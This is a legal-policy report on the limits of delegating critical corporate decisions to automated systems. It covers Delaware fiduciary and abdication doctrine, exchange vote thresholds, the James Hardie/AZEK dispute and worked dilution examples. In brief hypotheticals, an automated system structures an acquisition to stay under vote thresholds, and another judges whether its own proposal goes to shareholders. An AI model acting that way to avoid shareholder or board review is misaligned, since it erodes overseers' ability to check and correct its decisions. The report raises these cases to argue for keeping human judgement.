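# Limits on delegating major corporate decisions to automated systems

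## Who decides in a company, and what it means to hand a decision to software

A company is a legal entity that owns assets, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Shareholders supply its capital and elect a board of directors, who run the company or supervise the managers who do. Most company decisions have little effect on any one shareholder, but a few, such as a merger, a large issue of new shares or the sale of most of the assets, change the value of every share. In this report, "critical decisions" refers to these few, though statutes and stock-exchange rules use several narrower terms.

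Company law divides the power to make major corporate decisions among shareholders, directors and managers. An automated system, meaning software that produces a recommendation or takes an action without a person working out each step, can now screen possible purchases, value them and draft the paper that the board reads. The drafters of most company law never had to consider whether such a system may also make the decision.

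### Shareholders, the board and the officers

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, describe ownership of a firm as the right to take part in controlling it, mostly by voting for directors and on major transactions, together with the right to its net earnings. In an ordinary business company, investors normally hold both rights in proportion to the capital they put in.

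Shareholders' right to earnings ranks behind the claims of creditors. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, gives an example. A company is worth $100. It owes $40 to secured lenders, $10 to mezzanine lenders, who rank next, and $20 to unsecured creditors, which leaves $30 for the shareholders. If the company's value drops to $60, the two groups of lenders take $50, the unsecured creditors share the remaining $10 and the shareholders get nothing. Lawyers therefore call shareholders residual claimants. Shareholders also bear the loss from ordinary mistakes. If an error costs this company $10, a tenth of its value, the creditors can still be paid in full, but the shareholders lose a third of what they had.

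In a partnership, the people who bear the consequences of mistakes more or less make the decisions. By default, a majority of partners runs the ordinary business, and fundamental changes need everyone's consent. Armour and colleagues explain that neither rule works for a company with numerous and constantly changing owners, because informing them all and getting them to agree costs too much. Company statutes therefore give nearly all decisions to a board. In Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places each company's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board. Every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason.

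The officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, rank below the board. They propose business decisions and carry them out. The board approves the larger decisions, monitors the results, and hires or replaces the officers.

All this leaves shareholders dependent on people they cannot watch. A lender can write protections into the loan contract, but a shareholder has little beyond the vote. Limited liability caps a shareholder's loss at the sum invested, which makes it sensible to hold small stakes in many companies. Someone who holds hundreds of them has no good reason to study any one company closely. Even large shareholders may lack control. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, yet Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company with 13.6% of the equity, through shares that carry ten votes each.

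### An acquisition that goes wrong

A hypothetical company has 100 million shares trading at $50 each, for a market value of $5 billion. Many investors hold the shares, and none controls the company. The company is considering buying another firm, the target, for $1.5 billion. It would pay with $300 million in cash and 24 million new shares, worth $1.2 billion at the current price. This example ignores fees, taxes and any savings from combining the two businesses.

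If the target really is worth $1.5 billion, nobody gains or loses. The combined company is worth $5 billion plus $1.5 billion, less the $300 million in cash that has gone to the sellers. That makes $6.2 billion over 124 million shares, or $50 each. Now suppose that the target is worth only $1.2 billion, so that the buyer has overpaid by $300 million:

($5.0 billion + $1.2 billion − $0.3 billion) ÷ 124 million shares = $5.9 billion ÷ 124 million ≈ $47.58

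Each share has lost $2.42, or nearly 5% of its value. Together, the original shareholders have lost about $242 million. The sellers bear the other $58 million of the overpayment because they now hold 24 million of the shares, but they still gain $242 million overall.

An investor with 200 shares loses $484, whether she favoured the purchase, opposed it or never heard of it. Some legal systems and stock exchanges require a shareholder vote on purchases above a certain size, but a shareholder who opposes the purchase and is outvoted loses the same $2.42 a share. Selling after investors have recognised the mistake doesn't avoid the loss, because the price has already fallen.

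An automated pricing error on one product does far less damage than the bad acquisition. Suppose a company sells 10,000 units a day and its pricing software sets the price $2 too low. A manager notices after five days and corrects it. If sales volume stays the same, the error has cost $100,000, or a tenth of a cent per share. The acquisition costs the original shareholders more than 2,400 times as much, and no manager can reverse it the following week, because other people hold the new shares and the cash has been spent. Pricing software could do damage on the same scale if it mispriced the whole catalogue for a year. Whether a decision is critical therefore depends on its effect on shareholders generally, not on which department it comes from.

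### What directors owe, and what courts will review

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to use power over others' interests loyally and with care. Directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language account of the state's company law, loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's best interests and set aside their own. Care requires them to make informed decisions. They need not read everything, but they must critically review what is material to the decision.

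*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* concerned whose interests directors must serve. A Meta shareholder argued that directors should manage for diversified investors, because most investors spread their money across the whole market. Laster dismissed the claim and held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as residual claimants of the particular company. In the acquisition example, an index fund that owned the same percentage of the buyer and the target would break even on the overpayment, since it would gain as a seller what it lost as a buyer. On Laster's reasoning, the buyer's directors could not count that in the deal's favour.

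Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, informed and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The usual justification is that shareholders want directors to take sensible risks, and that directors who feared a lawsuit over every failure would take too few. The rule does not protect fraud, self-dealing or gross negligence (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025, *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*), and Delaware courts look more closely at some transactions, such as the sale of the company. Delaware also lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, but never for disloyalty.

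So if the directors in the example read and questioned the valuation but made an honest mistake, the shareholders will normally recover none of their $242 million. Their real protection was the quality of the directors' judgement before the purchase, which is why it matters who, or what, exercises that judgement.

### Delegation, reliance and abdication

Directors are not expected to value an acquisition target themselves. They can rely on others, which means using their information or advice but still making the decision. For example, a board relies on a bank when it commissions a valuation, asks about the assumptions behind it and then votes. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees, board committees and outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The provision does not mention automated systems, and treating one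 as an outside expert would extend it.

Delegation goes further by giving someone else the power to decide, so that the outcome no longer depends on the delegator's own judgement of the case. If the board authorises the finance chief to agree any price up to $1.5 billion, the price then depends on the finance chief's judgement. Boards delegate constantly, and large companies could not function otherwise, but the board keeps the duty to supervise.

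Abdication is delegation so extensive that directors can no longer exercise the judgement the law requires of them. Langenbucher (2025) argues in *Ownership and Trust* that a board abdicates if it commits itself, formally or in effect, to follow an AI system's recommendation, just as it would by making the same promise to a human adviser. The system may well be more capable than the directors, but in her view this does not justify the arrangement, because the shareholders did not vote for the system. She expects such cases to be rare, since most boards will hand over growing parts of the decision process but keep some judgement of the whole. She also rejects some scholars' view that merely using a system whose workings nobody can explain amounts to abdication.

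### Four degrees of automation

Engineers have long graded how much of a task a machine takes over. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These labels can mislead because other scales use them differently. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human and the agent leads the work, whereas in a scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the consultant is an AI that people call on when they want it. For company decisions, it is simpler to name four degrees after what the system does.

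| Degree | What the system does | The price of one product | The $1.5 billion acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informs | Supplies facts, forecasts or calculations | Reports that a rival has cut its price | Forecasts the target's earnings; officers and directors form their own view of whether to buy and at what price |
| 2. Recommends | Proposes a particular choice, which people accept or reject | Proposes $18 instead of $20; a manager confirms | Proposes this target, for 24 million shares and $300 million; the board votes |
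| 3. Acts within limits set by people | Chooses and carries out the choice inside bounds that people fixed beforehand | Moves the price between $17 and $22 | Picks a target in a named industry, agrees terms and commits the company, up to 24 million new shares and $300 million in cash |
| 4. Decides | Settles the matter without such bounds; people learn the result | Sets any price it calculates to be best | Settles whether to buy, what to buy and on what terms; directors learn of the deal afterwards, or sign it as a formality |

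The third degree is a safe compromise for the product, because a band of $17 to $22 holds any loss to a sum that shareholders would not notice. Similar limits do much less for the acquisition. The overpayment in the example happens within them, since a cap of $1.5 billion doesn't stop the system from paying $1.5 billion for a firm worth $1.2 billion. In the worst case, the target is worth nothing and the company is left with $4.7 billion over 124 million shares, or $37.90 a share, a loss of $12.10 a share with every limit respected. Tighter conditions would help, such as a required method of valuation or a second opinion, but the board would still have judged a class of purchases without judging this one.

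The line between the second degree and the fourth is also less firm than the table suggests. A board that approves whatever the system recommends is formally at the second degree but in practice close to the fourth. Langenbucher concedes that a clear distinction between preparing a decision and making it will often look artificial. Over-reliance can begin even lower, and *Defining AI Agents* lists it as a risk at level 1 of the autonomy scale it describes. The degrees therefore match the legal terms only roughly. Informing and recommending usually go with reliance, and acting within limits is a form of delegation. Whether the fourth degree is abdication depends on whether the law requires the directors' own judgement on the matter, which it plainly does not for the price of one product.

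A company can adopt more capable software without moving a decision further down the table. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design choice separate from capability. An excellent agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple task. They consider their lowest level well suited to high-stakes expert work, where errors have serious consequences and having no person in charge can make accountability a problem. In a company, directors and officers make the equivalent choice. They could keep even the best valuation system at the second degree if they wished, or if the law required it.

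Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, ask whether a company may entrust a merger to an algorithm. They locate the difficulty in the legal consequences rather than the software's technical ability to decide, and conclude that an algorithm cannot be the sole decider of strategic matters because these are too unpredictable and leave too much to discretion. That would rule out the fourth degree of delegation, but it does not obviously settle the third, in which people set the limits and the software decides within them. Existing rules give little direct help because, as *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) points out, they rest on an unstated assumption that the decision-makers are human. It therefore remains open whether some critical decisions should never reach the fourth degree, however well the system performs, and whether some of those should stop short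 even of the third, so that a person who owes duties to the shareholders has to judge the particular transaction as well as the limits around it.

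## How the law identifies decisions that matter to all shareholders

A rule that reserved some critical decisions for people would first need a way to identify them. Company law and stock-exchange rules already contain several ways to do this. Delaware's statute lists types of transaction, while stock exchanges mostly use size. Some courts consider how a transaction changes the company's character, and disclosure law depends on the likely effect on the share price.

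Legislators, exchanges and judges created these tests to divide power between boards and shareholders or, in disclosure law, to settle what companies must tell investors. None of the tests mentions automated systems, and they apply in the same way whether a director, a banker or software chose the deal. Using them to decide where a person's judgement is necessary extends them to a purpose their drafters did not have.

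### Types of transaction

Delaware requires a shareholder vote on most mergers, most changes to a company's charter, dissolution, and the sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets. The board normally acts first. For an asset sale, section 271, in the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, requires the board to find the terms expedient and in the company's best interests. Holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must then authorise the sale, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

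Section 271 therefore requires the board's own judgement as well as the shareholder vote. A board that let software choose the buyer and the price could not fix the problem by relying on the vote.

Lists of this kind are easy to apply, but the result depends on a transaction's legal form. Suppose the hypothetical company that overpaid for its $1.5 billion target is incorporated in Delaware. If it merges directly with the target and issues 24 million shares, its shareholders vote, because the statute exempts the surviving company only when the new shares are no more than 20% of those already outstanding. Buyers usually avoid this vote by creating a subsidiary and merging it with the target. The buyer is the subsidiary's only shareholder, so the buyer's own management gives the approval. The target's shareholders do vote, but in the example they gain $242 million.

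Shareholders can also lose the whole business through borrowing, without ever voting on it. The Delaware Code's *Mortgage or pledge of assets* (2025) allows a company to pledge everything it owns to a lender without a shareholder vote, unless its charter provides otherwise. If the lender enforces the pledge, it can sell the assets without a vote too.

### Size, and how to stay under it

The New York Stock Exchange closes part of the merger gap by requiring a listed company to hold a shareholder vote before it issues shares equal to 20% or more of the shares, or of the voting power, outstanding before the issue. Approval takes a majority of the votes cast. The exchange exempts public offerings for cash and, according to the National Law Review, private sales for cash at or above a minimum price close to the market price. The limit is 1% for shares issued to directors, officers and other insiders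 who pay in something other than cash or pay less than the market price.

Rule changes in 2021 made the exemption for private cash sales easier to use, except when the money goes towards an acquisition. According to the notice from the SEC, the American securities regulator, shares that a company sells to help pay for an acquisition can count towards the 20% threshold for a shareholder vote. If a buyer with 100 million shares outstanding gave 19 million new shares to the sellers and sold another 5 million privately to fund the same purchase, the total would be 24% and the buyer would need a vote.

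In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority measures the size of a transaction with "class tests". These compare the target's gross assets with the buyer's, the price with the buyer's market value, and the target's gross capital (broadly, its shares plus its long-term debt) with the buyer's. Until July 2024, companies with a premium listing in London needed a shareholder vote if any class test reached 25%. Since then, a transaction of that size has mainly required an announcement with prescribed details. The regulator thought the votes put listed companies at a disadvantage against bidders that needed none. It kept the vote for reverse takeovers, in which the target is at least as large as the buyer.

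Hong Kong's exchange still requires shareholder votes on large deals, and it grades deals by size. The highest of up to five ratios, for assets, profits, revenue, price and new shares, generally determines the grade. At 5%, the company must announce the deal. At 25%, the deal becomes a "major transaction" and needs shareholder approval. The heaviest disclosure requirements apply from 100% for an acquisition and 75% for a disposal.

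In the acquisition example, the buyer has a market value of $5 billion and pays $1.5 billion, so the price ratio is 30% in London and Hong Kong. The 24 million new shares are 24% of the existing 100 million, which is enough for a vote in New York. Now suppose that the buyer's advisers, or its software, change the mix to 19 million shares, worth $950 million, and $550 million in cash. The target is the same and so is the price, but New York no longer requires a vote. If the target again turns out to be worth only $1.2 billion, the result is:

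($5.0 billion + $1.2 billion − $0.55 billion) ÷ 119 million shares = $5.65 billion ÷ 119 million ≈ $47.48

| | 24 million shares and $300 million | 19 million shares and $550 million | $1.5 billion in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares as a percentage of the old | 24% | 19% | 0% |
| New York | Vote | No vote | No vote |
| Price as a percentage of the buyer's market value | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| London since July 2024 | Announcement | Announcement | Announcement |
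| Hong Kong | Vote | Vote | Vote |
| Loss per original share | $2.42 | $2.52 | $3.00 |

The versions of the purchase that don't require the New York vote cost the original shareholders more, because sellers bear part of the overpayment only to the extent that they are paid in shares. A test based on the number of new shares is therefore a poor guide to how much a bad purchase can cost. It protects voting power instead. The original shareholders keep 81% of the votes if the company issues 24 million shares, 84% if it issues 19 million, and all of them if it pays cash.

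Tests based on price do not have this weakness, though they have others. London's tests now lead to an announcement, which informs shareholders but does not let them refuse. UK directors also need shareholders' authority to issue shares, but shareholders usually give it once a year in general terms, for up to a third of the existing capital, and an issue of 24 million shares would normally fall within that limit.

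Avoiding a shareholder vote does not require bad faith. An automated system told to find the fastest and most certain way to complete a purchase would have good reason to choose issuing 19 million shares over 24 million, because the larger number would require a vote, which adds weeks and might fail. Human advisers do the same. To find out whether its system was avoiding shareholder votes, a board would have to ask it for the alternatives it rejected, and no exchange rule in this area requires that.

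### James Hardie and AZEK

A dispute in Australia shows how a stock exchange changes which decisions need a shareholder vote. On 24 March 2025 James Hardie, an Irish building-materials company listed on the Australian exchange ASX, agreed to buy AZEK, an American company, for US$8.75 billion in cash and shares. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The James Hardie Azek merger* (2025) puts the new shares at about 35% of James Hardie's existing capital. That would give AZEK's shareholders about 26% of the enlarged company, the figure ShareCafe reported. James Hardie's shareholders, unlike AZEK's, had no vote on the deal.

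*ASX's proposed 25% scrip cap*, by Clayton Utz, explains that ASX's rules bar a company from issuing more than 15% of its ordinary shares in any 12 months without a shareholder vote. Two exceptions lift this limit for a bidder in a regulated takeover or merger, one for shares it gives to the sellers (scrip) and one for shares it sells to raise cash for the deal. When the paper was written, a bidder could use these exceptions until the new shares equalled 100% of its existing shares.

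James Hardie asked ASX for a waiver because the exceptions covered deals under Australian law and the AZEK merger fell under American law. ASX granted it. According to Mallesons' *Let's let listed company directors take risks*, ASX had already published guidance that it would consider waivers for share-funded acquisitions in countries such as the United States. MinterEllison (2026) point out that a primary listing in the United States would have triggered a vote.

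Investors objected to the lack of a shareholder vote and to James Hardie's plan to move its primary listing to New York. In a letter that ASX (2025) published with its reply, they argued that the move would permanently change shareholders' rights and make it harder to hold the board accountable. Critics also thought that James Hardie was paying too much for AZEK and taking on too much debt. InvestorDaily's *ASX to review shareholder approval rules amid James Hardie scrutiny* reported that the company dropped its plan to change its ASX listing to "foreign exempt", a status that requires companies to follow few of ASX's rules, and promised a vote before any change of status. The acquisition still went ahead. Shareholders voted out the chair and two other directors in October 2025, but the new shares had been issued months earlier.

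ASX opened a consultation the same month. Much of the argument was about whether the size of a share issue in a takeover is a business judgement that the board should make. The law firm McCabes, in its *Response to consultation paper* (2026), dismissed that view as "merely reflexive" and called the 100% limit overly generous. The Law Council of Australia's *Shareholder approval of dilutive acquisitions and changes in admission status* (2025) opposed lowering the limit. The Australian Institute of Company Directors, in a submission summarised by AICD (2025), wanted changes only in response to a demonstrated systemic problem. One unpopular acquisition is not enough to show such a problem, although MinterEllison note that the merger of Southern Cross Austereo and Seven West Media raised the same question.

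The stronger objection was the practical one that a bidder needing a vote offers the seller less certainty. Gilbert + Tobin's *ASX's proposed shareholder approval rules for major scrip-funded M&A* (2026) warns that such a bidder may lose to private or foreign rivals. ASX's *Shareholder approval of dilutive acquisitions and changes in admission status* (2026) reports that 88% of responses expected a lower limit to make acquisitions harder for listed bidders, but 71% still supported one.

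In that paper, published in June 2026, ASX proposed a 25% limit for companies in the S&P/ASX 300, an index of the largest listed companies. These companies would need a shareholder vote if the new shares they issued for a takeover or merger came to 25% or more of their existing ordinary shares. Smaller companies would keep the 100% limit. The same rules would cover Australian and foreign transactions, which would remove the need for waivers like James Hardie's. ASX's *Recent rule amendments* lists the changes on shareholder approval as effective from 21 October 2026.

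James Hardie's 35% share issue would have needed a shareholder vote under the June proposal. A bidder in its position could now avoid the vote by issuing 24% and borrowing the rest, which would mean taking on even more of the debt that critics disliked. ASX had asked whether shareholders should vote on every significant change in a company's activities, however the company pays for it. A clear majority of respondents said no. ASX agreed, partly because a purchase without new shares does not dilute anyone's voting rights. That reasoning is coherent if the concern is dilution, but it exempts the all-cash purchase in the table, the most expensive mistake of the three, from a vote.

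The proposal also lets shareholders raise the 25% limit in advance, for up to three years, without seeing any particular deal, because ASX wanted companies to be able to negotiate in confidence. Shareholders who agree to this approve only the higher limit and leave each transaction to the directors. If the directors then let an automated system choose transactions within that limit, nobody with a stake in the company or a duty to it would have assessed the actual purchase.

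### Character

A fixed percentage threshold gives boards certainty, but it also lets them keep a transaction just below it. Courts in Delaware and Germany have instead considered how a transaction affects the company.

Delaware's statute does not define "substantially all" of a company's assets (Faegre Drinker, 2022), so judges have had to. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), the Court of Chancery held that a sale needs a shareholder vote if the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company's operation and if the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. The court found that Signal did not need a vote to sell its oil business, which made up about a quarter of its total assets.

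In later cases, whether a sale needed a shareholder vote did not follow from the percentage of assets sold. Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* describes *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), in which a sale of 51% of a company's assets needed a vote because the company was abandoning its historically profitable line of business. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a sale of 80% did not need one because the company's business was trading in securities. In *Hollinger* (2004), a newspaper group sold the British *Daily Telegraph* and its sister titles, which made up a little over half of the group's value. The court allowed the sale without a vote because a substantial and profitable business remained, and it read "substantially all" to mean essentially everything.

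*What Constitutes a Sale of "All or Substantially All" of a Company's Assets* (Weinstein, Banks and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent case in which shareholders of Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, argued that it should have held a vote before selling its "crown jewel" division. The court dismissed the case. A post on the DealLawyers.com blog, *Del. Chancery Addresses "Substantially All" Issue in Asset Deal Challenge* (2023), criticises the *Gimbel* standard as so loose that its results are unpredictable.

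Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further by requiring a shareholder vote that no statute mentioned. In *Holzmüller* (1982), a management board had moved the company's port business, about 80% of its assets, into a wholly owned subsidiary. The company still owned the business, but the management board now cast the votes in the subsidiary, so shareholders had lost their direct say over the company's main business. The court held that the board should have put the move to a shareholder vote, because it affected shareholders' rights and property so seriously that the board could not reasonably believe it was free to act alone.

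Two *Gelatine* rulings in 2004 narrowed the *Holzmüller* doctrine to exceptional cases. The measure must come close to changing the company's constitution, and its economic weight must be roughly that of the *Holzmüller* transfer. If shareholders have a vote, three-quarters of the capital represented must approve. Even large acquisitions may fall outside the doctrine. In 2010 a Frankfurt appeal court held that Commerzbank's board had not needed a shareholder vote to buy Dresdner Bank. The acquisition in the example would not come near the German threshold, and *Gimbel* does not apply to it because section 271 covers only sales.

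Qualitative tests, such as whether a sale would affect the company's purpose, are harder to avoid by adjusting the numbers, but someone has to apply them. A company can program a system to stop when a share issue reaches 20%, but to apply the purpose test, the system has to judge what the company's purpose is. A capable AI model could offer a reasonable opinion, as a lawyer would. But if that opinion settles whether the model's own proposal goes to shareholders, the company has also delegated the decision about whether they get a vote. A mistake would then be hard to notice, because no vote would draw attention to it.

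### Likely effect on the share price

The closest legal test of whether a decision matters to shareholders generally is the materiality standard in disclosure law. Under American law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This standard is hard to apply to an event that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks three times and then announced a merger, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Lower courts had disagreed about whether merger talks could be material before the two sides agreed in principle. The US Supreme Court held that they could, and that materiality depends on how likely the event is and how significant it would be for the company.

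Courts consider both the probability and the size of a possible event. They don't multiply the two, but doing so illustrates the principle. If talks have a 10% chance of ending in an acquisition that would take $2.42 off each share, the expected loss is about 24 cents per share. At 50%, it is $1.21. A remote chance of a very large event can therefore matter as much as a near-certain small one, and there is no fixed figure at which an expected effect becomes material.

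In *Basic*, the Court pointed to board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations as evidence that a merger is probable. All of these involve people. An automated system that may agree terms within limits could go from screening targets to a signed contract without any of these steps. A court would then have to look at the system's logs and the authority the board had given it. The board's decision to grant that authority could itself be material, if investors would care that software can spend $1.5 billion. Both points extend *Basic*, where the Court did not need to consider them.

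Materiality determines what a company must disclose, not who must make the decision. In the United States, a company can often stay silent about a material fact until a specific duty to disclose arises, so long as it does not mislead anyone. Australia is stricter, requiring an ASX company to tell the market immediately once it is aware of information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on its share price, with exceptions for matters such as confidential, incomplete negotiations. A class action filed in June 2026 invokes this duty against James Hardie, accusing the company of failing to tell the market about material issues affecting its financial performance (Neilson, 2026, *Shareholder class action filed against James Hardie*).

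Under ASX's definition of "aware", a company is aware of information when one of its officers has it, or ought reasonably to have come across it in the course of their duties. The rule does not treat what software has detected as the company's knowledge. If a forecasting system detects a collapse in orders on Monday and no officer opens the report until Friday, the question is whether an officer should have known sooner. Automated reporting probably makes such a delay harder to excuse, because an officer could easily have opened the report.

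### Many small decisions

All of these tests work best on a single large transaction, but an automated system may make thousands of small ones. Exchanges have long faced a similar problem when companies split a deal into pieces to stay under a limit, and they respond with aggregation rules, which add the pieces together.

ASX's 15% limit has aggregation built in. ASX's *Changes in capital and new issues* (2019) sets the number of shares that a company may still issue without a vote as:

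(A × 15%) − C

A is roughly the number of ordinary shares 12 months ago, plus any issued since then with approval or under most of the exceptions. C is the number of shares issued during those 12 months that count toward the limit. A company that started with 100 million shares can issue 15 million without approval. If it has already issued 6 million of those, it can issue 9 million more, regardless of why it issued the first 6 million.

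The exceptions let a company issue more than 15% of its shares in a year without a vote. Shares issued in a takeover under the exception increase A, the base for the 15% limit, but do not count in C, the shares already issued against that limit. Under the 2019 wording, a company with 100 million shares that issued 24 million more for a takeover could issue another 15% of 124 million, or 18.6 million, for unrelated purposes. It would then have issued 42.6 million new shares in a year without a vote.

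Other rules add transactions together only if they are connected. New York's 20% rule covers a "series of related transactions". London and Hong Kong generally aggregate deals from the past 12 months if they are with the same seller, involve shares in the same company, or together take the buyer into a substantial new line of business. ASX can combine separate share issues if it considers them part of one larger transaction.

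Suppose the hypothetical company has an automated system buy small competitors. Over a year, the system buys thirty private businesses from thirty unrelated owners. It pays $50 million for each, in the form of 800,000 new shares and $10 million in cash, but each business is worth $40 million. In total, the company has issued 24 million shares and paid $300 million in cash for businesses worth $1.2 billion, and its original shareholders have lost $2.42 a share, the same as in the single acquisition.

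If the company is listed in Australia and has issued no other shares, the running total stops the company at the nineteenth purchase, which would take the new shares from 14.4 million to 15.2 million. In New York, each purchase adds only 0.8%, and thirty purchases from strangers do not look related. London and Hong Kong would probably also treat them as separate, since the sellers are different and the company was already in this business. There is a fair argument that the purchases are related, because one system made all thirty in pursuit of one objective and the board approved the programme as a whole. But the rules do not cover whether a common decision-maker makes transactions related, and exchanges wrote them when a board or a deal team would have considered each purchase.

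Frequent dealing can make a shareholder vote less likely. In *Hollinger*, the court noted that buying and selling independent businesses had become part of the company's ordinary course of business, and a sale in the ordinary course is less likely to meet the *Gimbel* test. On that reasoning, if an automated system traded subsidiaries every month, each later sale would look more routine. A court would still have to consider how much of the company remained.

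Aggregation rules do not cover ordinary trading. The pricing error described earlier cost $20,000 a day on one product. If the same software made the same error on 33 such products for a year, it would cost $241 million, almost as much as the original shareholders lost on the acquisition. The New York and Australian limits would not apply, because the company issued no shares. London and Hong Kong exclude ordinary sales from their tests. The company would eventually have to disclose the loss as material, since investors would want to know about it, but disclosure would not recover the money.

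A board that wanted to aggregate by system could use ASX's formula and cap the total that one system may commit in any 12 months, whether or not the transactions are related. A cap of $250 million would have stopped the purchasing programme after five businesses, when the overpayment was $50 million. It would not have stopped the pricing error, because software that sets prices too low commits no money. To catch that error, the board would need a different measure, such as the gap between actual and expected revenue across the whole catalogue.

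## Decisions a board must take itself, and how far it may fix them in advance

When a major decision goes to shareholders, the board has already approved it, and company law limits how far directors can delegate that approval. Delaware's courts have developed these limits case by case, while Japan and India list the restricted matters in their statutes. These rules deal with delegates such as officers, committees and appraisers, so applying them to automated systems means extending them. The American rule on planned share trading, by contrast, explicitly mentions computer programs.

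### The directors' own judgement

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts the board in charge of the company, but allows the charter to give some of the board's powers to "such person or persons" as it names. Without such a clause, directors can still delegate work to officers and employees, but they cannot delegate everything.

The leading case on what directors must decide themselves is *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), which Laster (2024) describes, along with its successors, in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. Six shareholders had chosen eight directors, a majority of the board. Under the shareholders' agreement, all eight had to vote the way any seven of them agreed on, or the way an arbitrator decided if seven could not agree. The shareholders promised to remove any director who voted differently. The court refused to uphold the arrangement because it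 took away "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgement on management.

The court did not consider whether the arbitrator was competent in business. If the shareholders had put a capable AI model in the arbitrator's place, the directors would have been just as bound, and the same objection would apply.

*Canal Capital v. French* (1992) states that a board may not delegate duties "at the heart" of managing the company. Else and Pileggi quote that case in *Corporate Directors Must Consider Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Effective Corporate Governance* and argue that a board would be making a prohibited delegation if it relied solely on AI to make the company's decisions.

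A board can also lose its freedom to decide without formally giving it up. In *Grimes v. Donald*, a chief executive's contract let him leave with up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors could no longer afford to overrule him. The Court of Chancery accepted that a board may not abdicate "either formally or effectively", but saw no evidence that $20 million would deter the board of such a strong company. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 1996. It added that every business decision limits later ones, since a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. The court in *Politan* (2023) let a similar challenge proceed because that chief executive could collect up to $1 billion if just two directors changed.

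A software contract could have the same effect. If the hypothetical company's supplier charged $1 million whenever the board rejected an acquisition that the system proposed, the directors could ignore the charge, which amounts to one cent a share. If the charge were $500 million, a tenth of the company's value, the directors would still have the formal right to reject the acquisition but would not be free to do so in practice.

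### Why a price limit is not enough

Several boards have tried to keep control by setting limits and letting someone else decide the rest. Laster discusses four such cases, and the court rejected the arrangement in each one.

| Case | What the board left open | Who was to settle it | The board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Field* (1949) | How many shares to issue in exchange for another party's shares | An appraiser | A cap and a floor |
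| *Clarke* (1969) | Whether to sell all the assets, and on what terms | The president and the secretary | A minimum price |
| *Jackson* (1994) | Whether shareholders should get more in a merger | An appraiser | A minimum payment |
| *Nagy* (2000) | The price in a merger | The buyer, after consulting a financial adviser | No price stated |

These arrangements resemble the third degree of automation, in which a system acts within limits that people set, except that a person takes the system's place. The objection in *Field* was that the directors had committed the company before they saw the appraisal. In *Clarke*, the court pointed out that the officers' view of what was best for the company might differ from the board's.

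Suppose the hypothetical company's board authorises a system to sell all its assets for at least $5 billion, and the system accepts an offer of exactly that. The limit guaranteed shareholders $50 a share, but directors who saw the offer might have held out for $5.6 billion, which is $6 a share more, or decided not to sell at all. Under the reasoning in *Clarke*, the authorisation was invalid even if $5 billion was a fair price.

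The four cases are narrower than they first appear, because each concerned a step that Delaware's statute gives to the board: issuing shares, selling substantially all the assets or agreeing to a merger. No section specifically requires the board to approve a cash purchase of another company's shares, so anyone challenging an automated purchase of that kind would have to rely on the general rule in section 141(a). A $1.5 billion purchase by a $5 billion company very likely lies at the heart of management. A single $50 million purchase in a programme of thirty probably does not, although the programme as a whole might.

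A board could argue that it used its judgement when it chose the system. *Sample v. Morgan* (2007) gives this some support, because the court said that a board that signs a five-year exclusive energy contract has exercised its authority, not abdicated it. In *Chapin*, though, the trustees of a non-profit corporation had agreed in advance who would succeed each of them, and the court was not persuaded by a lawyer's argument that they had used their judgement in making the agreement.

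Laster reconciles the cases by distinguishing commercial contracts, which section 141(a) does not restrict, from arrangements about who governs the company. A licence for valuation software looks commercial, but a clause binding the board to accept the software's valuation is about who decides, like the appraisal clauses in *Field* and *Jackson*. In a related ruling, *AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a bylaw can regulate how directors decide but cannot dictate the decision. By that logic, a bylaw could require the board to obtain a system's valuation before every acquisition, but not to follow it.

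### Committees and unfinished agreements

Boards routinely pass work to committees of their own members. For companies formed since July 1996, Section 141(c) sets two limits on this. A committee cannot approve, or recommend to shareholders, anything on which the statute requires a shareholder vote, apart from electing or removing directors. It also cannot change the bylaws. A committee can negotiate a merger, but the full board has to approve it.

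Section 141(c) concerns board committees, but it also makes it harder to argue that a board may delegate the approval of a merger to software. Committee members are directors, elected by shareholders and owing them fiduciary duties. If the board cannot let a committee approve a merger, it would be strange if it could let a system that owes no duties do so.

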